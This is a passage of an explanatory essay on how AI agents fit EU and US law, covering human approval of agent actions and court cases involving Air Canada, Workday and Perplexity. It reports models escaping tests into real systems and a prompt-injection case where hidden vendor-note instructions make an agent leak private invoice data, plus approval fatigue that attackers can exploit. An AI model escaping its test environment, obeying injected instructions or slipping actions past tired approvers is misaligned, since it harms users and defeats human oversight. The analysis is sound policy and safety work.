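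A narrower argument is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg this, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Commission would then have to show only that the company should have assessed its risks properly, not that the Act regulates the test itself.

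Suppose the company that trained the invoice program's model tests its next model in a mock furniture business with a fake bank. Someone misconfigures the network, and the model logs into the real timber supplier's computers and deletes a week of orders. If the Commission is right, the AI Office can ask whether the company assessed this risk and fine it if it didn't. If the sceptics are right, the supplier has to rely on other laws, which have their own difficulties. For example, Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it did not willingly let the product leave its control.

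### From questions to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, and not only to companies that had reported break-ins. The requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming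 harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The dispute over testing therefore remains open, and no court has ruled on it.

The Commission has treated at least one test incident as reportable. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required after an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A court could interpret the Act differently.

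Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its strongest powers would have little effect in these cases. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but that changes little if the model isn't there. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which doesn't depend on removing a product. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model involved and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

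### Uses that the seller leaves out

Another gap arises because the Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documents. A general-purpose office agent may be able to rank job applicants and assess whether customers can repay a loan, but if its provider never mentions either use, a narrow reading would leave the system outside the high-risk rules.

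The European Commission rejects this reading in its draft guidelines of May 2026. If a provider presents a system as useful for many kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough either. Suppose the seller of the invoice program expands it into a general office agent. Its terms forbid using the agent for recruitment, but a video on its website shows the agent sorting 200 CVs. Under the draft, the agent would be high-risk because the video promotes the use the terms forbid. To avoid this, the seller would have to remove the video and state the same limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. Requiring a person to confirm every ranking wouldn't help, because human involvement has no effect on the classification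 under the draft, according to Arthur Cox.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this "may set a high bar", because many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in areas such as recruitment, legal research and public administration. The approach could also be too broad. A company that sells a general assistant might have to meet requirements designed for recruitment software, even if few of its customers use the assistant for hiring. But the alternative would let a provider advertise an agent for every use while accepting almost no responsibility for those uses.

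Agents raise a further difficulty that a clear description may not solve. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which only the user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. For example, a manager at the furniture maker might ask the office agent to reduce late payments. The agent could then predict which private customers won't pay and refuse them credit. The manager set an ordinary business goal, and the seller excluded credit checks in all its materials, but the agent has arguably performed one. The draft's general principles address what providers describe and people who change a system's purpose, but not an agent that arrives at a high-risk use by itself.

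The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026, with no final version published.

### Tools from other companies

What an agent can do also depends on tools that its provider may not have made. Suppose the invoice program uses a *connector*, sold by a third company, that turns a structured request into a bank transfer. The connector follows fixed rules, so it is not a general-purpose model and probably not an AI system. According to the draft guidelines, not every software application or automated decision-making system falls under the Act.

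The connector's maker releases an update that lets any connected program add new payees, which only the clerk could do before. If the scaffold automatically fetches the connector's list of operations, the model can now request the one that adds payees. The invoice program can then pay a company it has never dealt with, although nobody has changed the model or the scaffold.

The connector's maker has no duty under the Act to warn anyone. Paying timber suppliers probably isn't a high-risk use. If it were, Article 25(4) would require the program's provider to have a written agreement with suppliers of tools as well as models, though it exempts most tools released under free and open-source licences. Such an agreement works only if the provider knows who its suppliers are, and some agents can find new tools or call on other AIs while they work.

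There are good reasons not to regulate every toolmaker. The connector may also work with ordinary accounting software, and its maker may not know that a customer has attached an agent to it. The furniture maker chose to give the program access to its bank account and is better placed to limit that access.

Reed and colleagues agree that the organisation using an AI should remain primarily responsible, but they doubt that it can manage all the risks alone. Suppliers may keep knowledge of a risk confidential, or may not know that they have created one. Some risks may arise only when several companies' products interact, as with the connector and the scaffold. They suggest allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research and sells AI products, so it has an interest in how responsibility is allocated, though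 the researchers state that the views are their own.

### Are the existing definitions enough?

Gardhouse and colleagues cite such cases to criticise "artifact-centric" regulation, which attaches duties to a particular model or system. They argue that it will probably miss risks that arise only when people deploy agents. They also argue that requiring providers to disclose information isn't enough when responsibility is split among many companies, and that occasional checks don't let regulators oversee agents properly or intervene in time.

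In one of their examples, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine business. After the first trial lost money, the company improved the model and the oversight, and the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small and this is only one case, but it shows that an assessment of a system in one setting may not hold in another.

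The Commission replies that the existing law already covers agents because its definitions of a model and a system include them. In September, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but he told Soares that it lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people.

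This is a good reply to the claim that agents fall outside the Act altogether. New definitions wouldn't by themselves give the AI Office more engineers, and a separate category for agents could start new arguments about which products belong in it. But the reply doesn't cover the connector, whose maker the definitions leave out, or explain when the duties for an unreleased model begin.

Some of the detailed standards are also missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply. The Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice doesn't provide the same presumption.

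### Laws that start with the developer

Two American state laws avoid part of the problem by placing duties on the company that trains a model. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar scope in its final form. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

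Whether a model is on the market matters much less under SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, so a company can't avoid this duty by saying it hasn't released a model.

SB 53 is less useful once something has gone wrong. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Other reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A model could therefore break into three companies during a test without its developer having to report it under the law.

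Lawmakers deliberately left out smaller developers to spare them the cost of compliance. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $40 million trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 doesn't apply. In the EU, the same model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the start-up would have the strictest model duties once it put the model on the EU market. A better scaffold wouldn't bring the model under SB 53, because the law counts only computation used in training.

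Both state laws also leave out companies that train no large models of their own. The seller of the invoice program and the maker of its bank connector would have no duties under either law, even if the two products together made it possible for the program to pay a stranger.

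## Does a human approver turn an agent back into a tool?

A company can say that its AI isn't autonomous because a person makes the final decision. This claim includes the person within the system's boundary, and it could be correct, since a tool leaves the last step to its user. If the furniture maker lowered its payment limit from €5,000 to zero, the invoice program couldn't pay anyone until the clerk clicked "approve". But the program would still choose which supplier to pay, how much and when, so whether the clerk decides anything depends on what happens before the clerk approves the payment.

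### When approval is a decision

For approval to matter, the person has to see the relevant facts, have time to consider them, be able to refuse, and actually refuse when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to do something about it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

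A "refuse" button alone doesn't give a human approver real power to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding it must also carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". For example, a clerk whose manager counts approved invoices per hour has a reason to approve them without checking carefully.

The request may also leave out facts the approver needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user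 wanted to keep private.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
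| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

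### 400 requests in a day

If the invoice program proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each. This seems like plenty, since volunteers who read the full log typically took 38.6 seconds.

But the clerk has 72 seconds per request only if they take no breaks and have no other work. A ten-minute phone call to check a supplier's new bank details uses up the time for more than eight requests. If the clerk has only an hour a day for approvals, each request gets 9 seconds.

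People do make decisions at about that speed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, spending an average of 142 seconds on the whole set, or about 8 seconds per action. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people approved 40.3% of these. Some were fairly mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% let the assistant read private messages. Participants still reported feeling highly in control.

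Yan let another group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. So giving people more ways to control an agent doesn't ensure they will use them.

If 4 of the clerk's 400 daily requests were harmful and the clerk approved 32.5% of those, as with the full log, about 1.3 would go through each day instead of all 4. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and a clerk who rarely sees one may be less alert.

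### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions of experience, this rose to over 40%. The default settings at the time required approval for each action, so these users had chosen to turn that requirement off.

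Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a safety check. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help.

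Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe and a careful user would approve those too. To test whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit, someone has to include a request that a careful person would refuse.

In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 72 seconds per request, the furniture maker's clerk would reach 50 requests in an hour.

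The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default on several plans. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Because the check is software, the approver is now inside the boundary of the deployed system, and "a person approves each action" no longer describes the default product, even if the model is the same.

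Other evidence suggests that manual approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

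People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users can also reject a plan to ask for a better one, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But a plan gives a person more to decide than a single command does.

### Following wrong advice

A person who reviews an AI's recommendation may defer to it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

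PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another experiment, with 450 people, in which half were motivated with a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. That half rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. A clerk usually gets no immediate feedback, because a wrong payment may not come to light for months.

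An AI's errors can mislead experts too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Researchers had added serious errors to the advice for one randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that showing them ratings of the advice's accuracy raised their scores by 7.6 percentage points.

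People don't always defer to an AI's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and others in which people often overrode the AI. The review also reports evidence that racial bias may explain some of the overrides, so they aren't necessarily improvements. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't, which is evidence that the physicians weren't copying from it wholesale.

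These results come from very different tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. So no single rate of deference would apply to the furniture maker's clerk. But the studies show that having a reviewer, even a trained one, is weak evidence that someone will catch a mistake.

### The driver as part of the system

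Car makers have dealt with this boundary for longer than AI companies have. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0 provides no sustained automation, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1 steers or controls speed.
- Level 2 does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3 drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked.
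- Level 4 drives by itself in certain conditions and doesn't need anyone to take over.
- Level 5 drives by itself wherever a person could.

A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour while the driver does nothing visible. It still counts as driver assistance because the car does only part of the driving, and the design leaves the driver responsible for the rest, which is noticing hazards and responding to them.

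The standard clearly states what the person must do, so the boundary is easy to check. However, a level describes how the manufacturer designed a feature to work. A Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver falls asleep, although nobody is supervising it. Similarly, an approval step in an agent's design is not evidence that the approver is reading the requests.

California's dispute with Tesla was about marketing that seemed to suggest its cars didn't need a driver. Tesla's Autopilot helps a car accelerate, brake and stay in its lane, and Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Tesla's marketing used these names from May 2021 and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said the cars couldn't operate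 as autonomous vehicles then or at the time of its decision.

The DMV brought its case in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the original names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

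Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports that Tesla could either stop using the name "Autopilot" or confirm that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them. The name leaves out the driver, so Tesla could keep it only if its cars did not need one. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

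Tesla called the decision a "consumer protection" order in a case where "not one single customer came forward" to report a problem. It also argued that the DMV had known about the branding for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Neither the lack of complaints nor the decision shows how many drivers misunderstood their role.

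### A human decision in targeting

Armed forces and their suppliers make the same claim about far more serious decisions. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision.

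One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in it. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the cause by 26 November.

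A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because many people can review targets at once and may have started reviewing them before the war. Amodei's statement may be entirely accurate, but to judge how much protection the human decision gave, an investigator would also need to know what the person who approved the Minab strike saw, how much time they had and whether they could realistically have refused.

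### What the AI Act expects of the person

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions for real approval, but they don't set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. They apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably wouldn't cover the clerk who approves timber payments.

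Adding a human approver may not keep a system out of the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts some systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit, but only if they pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption can cover a system that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment. It never applies if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their finances.

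Suppose the furniture maker's clerk decides which private customers may buy kitchens on credit. A program that sorts the customers' letters by date could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores their ability to repay profiles them, so it could not qualify even if the clerk made every final decision.

### Who makes the choices

Describing the human approver as part of the system is fair when the approver can change the outcome and there is evidence that they do so when necessary. It is misleading when the approver only confirms choices the software has already made. For example, a clerk who is shown one proposed payment doesn't see the cheaper supplier the program ruled out or the warning it left out of its summary.

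A company can give the person more of the choice by moving the decision earlier. The clerk could review a plan for the week's payments, or set limits on suppliers and amounts. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers return control to a person who can change a proposed action's details before it runs, as the Singapore Consensus notes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes human authority as being able to delegate a limited task, see what the agent did, intervene while it is working and contest the result. A person could have all of this without approving 400 separate actions. The deployed system would still be an agent, working within limits a person chose.

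Responsibility should depend on these choices too. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), an overseer is morally responsible for a failure only if they could understand it and had some causal influence on it. Otherwise they may become a scapegoat. The furniture maker therefore can't make a bad payment the clerk's fault just by putting the clerk's name on the approval.

The company could also test the clerk who approves payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. They might disagree less because they have become more acquiescent or because the agent has improved. To tell the difference, the company could plant 20 forged invoices among a month's genuine requests, with a dummy account to receive the money. Whatever the result, it would be true that a person approves every payment. But if the clerk stopped 18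 of the forgeries, the company could tell its insurer that a person provides a real check on payments. If the clerk stopped 2, the insurer should assess the program almost as if it paid suppliers by itself.

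## Do companies describe the same product differently to customers and to courts?

Companies sometimes do, but two different descriptions don't always contradict each other. Perplexity, an AI company, publicly compared its shopping assistant to an employee, and then in court to the Safari browser. Workday sells AI "agents" for recruiters, but told a court that its older recruiting software doesn't screen or recommend anyone. The well-known Air Canada chatbot case is weaker evidence, because the tribunal wrote the most quoted description of the airline's position.

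### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund.

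An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline denied liability before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

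So "separate legal entity" is Rivers's interpretation, not a quotation from Air Canada. The argument Rivers reports would also have applied to human employees, so the airline may not have meant that the chatbot was unusually independent. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, and that its contract terms protected it, though it didn't supply those terms.

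In its argument, Air Canada treated the chatbot as separate from the company. Rivers called it "just a part of Air Canada's website" and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024, Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

Rivers didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent in the technical sense. The chatbot answered a question and left Moffatt to buy the tickets, so it was a tool under the working criteria, and Air Canada was still liable for what it said. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously focused on pre-programmed tools. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts. It also contains no earlier description of the chatbot by Air Canada, so it shows the company disowning its product's statement,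 not describing the product in two ways.

### Recruitment software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

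The US laws Mobley relied on cover employers, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that these laws didn't apply to it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's main claims to continue. She reasoned that a company can become an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants.

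Lin contrasted Workday's tools, which Mobley described as playing a part in deciding whom to hire, with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the hiring decision.

At the hearing, Lin had also asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that if the vendor could not be an agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

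The legal agent in this argument is Workday, not its software. The test depends on which task the employer delegated, and the court found no legal difference in delegating it to "an automated agent versus a live human one". A vendor could therefore be a legal agent even if its program only follows a fixed list of rules and is not an AI agent. A vendor whose AI agent only booked interview rooms would probably not be the employer's agent, however many steps the AI took by itself.

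Workday's marketing uses "agent" in the technical sense. In September 2024, two months after Lin's order, Workday (2024) announced a "Recruiter Agent" with the slogan "Find and Hire the Best Talent Faster". By May 2025, Workday (2025) was calling itself "the AI platform for managing people, money, and agents". According to Techzine, Workday claims the Recruiter Agent helped General Motors reduce candidate screening by 70%.

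In a 2025 court filing, Workday said that it does not recommend or screen candidates and that its customers make the hiring decisions. It described Workday Recruiting, the product it assumed Mobley meant, as "off the shelf" software that customers buy as they would buy Microsoft Word.

These statements are mostly about different products, though they sound contradictory. Workday says that when Mobley sued, Workday Recruiting was its only product that could even arguably include AI. The company announced the Recruiter Agent later. The comparison with Word was also about how customers buy the software, and Workday added that they can configure it in many ways.

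A closer comparison is with a line from Workday's website, quoted in Lin's order, in which the company promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (Dispositioning candidates means settling the outcome of their applications, often by rejecting them.) In its filing, Workday acknowledges that a customer can set the software to reject, for example, everyone unwilling to relocate, but says that the software only follows the customer's settings and that this feature involves no AI. Both statements can be true, because the website describes what the software does after setup and the filing stresses who chose the rule.

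The remaining dispute is about features that score applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes one, Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with a job posting. This feature screens applicants if screening means producing a score that recruiters use, but the recruiter does the screening if it means rejecting applicants. Workday draws the system's boundary around the software, excluding the recruiter, whereas Lin considered the whole hiring process and asked which part the employer had handed over.

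No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether the company was its customers' agent. In 2024, Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, a step that required Mobley to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

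On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said there was no evidence that its AI features had scored most of these people. It also noted that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the features caused the rejections, although an employer can reject people for different reasons with and without software. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

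### A shopping assistant

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate. The browser on the user's computer carries out the instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

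Amazon and Perplexity disagree about who is visiting Amazon's store when someone shops through Perplexity's Comet. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally preventing it from identifying "the Comet AI agent". Amazon said this made security risks harder to manage. Its public statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*, compared Comet to food delivery apps, saying that these apps deal with restaurants as separate businesses and should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

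Perplexity answered in a public post that Amazon did not believe in people's "right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee", CX Dive reports. But in the same post, reproduced in Sneos' *Intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), Perplexity wrote, "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Safari filling in a customer's address and payment details. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026).

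Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a company describing one product in different ways. An employee is a separate person, while a form-filling feature is part of the user's browser. The difference matters because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A human assistant who logged in with a customer's password would probably count as a person accessing Amazon's computers, so comparing the product to an employee would not have helped Perplexity in court.

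However, Perplexity hid neither description, and its public post combined them. It consistently claimed that the assistant acts for the user, with the user's permission, while Amazon consistently treated the assistant as a separate party. Both companies also had commercial interests. Amazon has its own shopping agent, Rufus. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's view that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

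The courts have so far disagreed too. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law and barred it from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended that order while it considered the case. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," as reported by Stockopedia, and suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers.

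On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central finding that the assistant, no matter how sophisticated, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before the court, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help.

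In this opinion, "tool" means something that is not a person, and the court also calls the technology "agentic AI". The ruling therefore does little to support a claim that the assistant only answers questions.

The ruling also depends on how Perplexity built the product. Suppose the furniture maker's clerk asks Comet to buy sandpaper on Amazon. The browser on the office laptop contacts Amazon, so under the ruling the clerk is accessing Amazon. If a provider instead ran the browser on its own servers and logged in with the clerk's password, a court might decide that the provider had accessed Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls this question open, and also whether the answer would change for more autonomous agents. Perplexity sells such an agent, called Computer, which it says can run for hours or even months, according to Semafor's *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super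 agent*.

Calling the assistant a tool doesn't remove responsibility for what it does. If the user is the one accessing the site, Amazon may be able to take action against the user, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in a comment on McCarthy's article. The judges noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its users. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for harm the assistant causes.

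Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the lower court, which hasn't yet decided it.

These disputes can't show how common conflicting descriptions are. Lawsuits give companies a reason to stress whichever description helps them, and most products never end up in court.

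### Selling ordinary automation as agents

Some sellers have the opposite incentive and exaggerate how much their software does by itself. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner used the term "agent washing" for rebranding chatbots, assistants and older automation as agents without adding much agentic ability. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real". Gartner published the estimate without listing the companies or providing a test that outsiders could repeat, and the number depends on its definition of an agent. The estimate suggests that the label is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of exactly how many sellers misuse it.

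Customers can rarely tell from a performance figure whether a product is an agent. Workday's 70% figure for General Motors could apply to an agent that chooses its own next step or to a workflow whose every step the developer fixed. To tell which it is, a customer would need to know what determines the next step and what the software can do without approval.

Regulators have acted against exaggerated claims of automation, though not necessarily over the word "agent". In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine.

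Presto's claim left out the people who helped with the orders, much as Tesla's "Autopilot" name left out the driver. Presto credited the deployed system with work that only the human-AI system could do. A restaurant that relied on the claim could underestimate its costs and wrongly assume that no worker would hear its customers.

### A defence that California has ruled out

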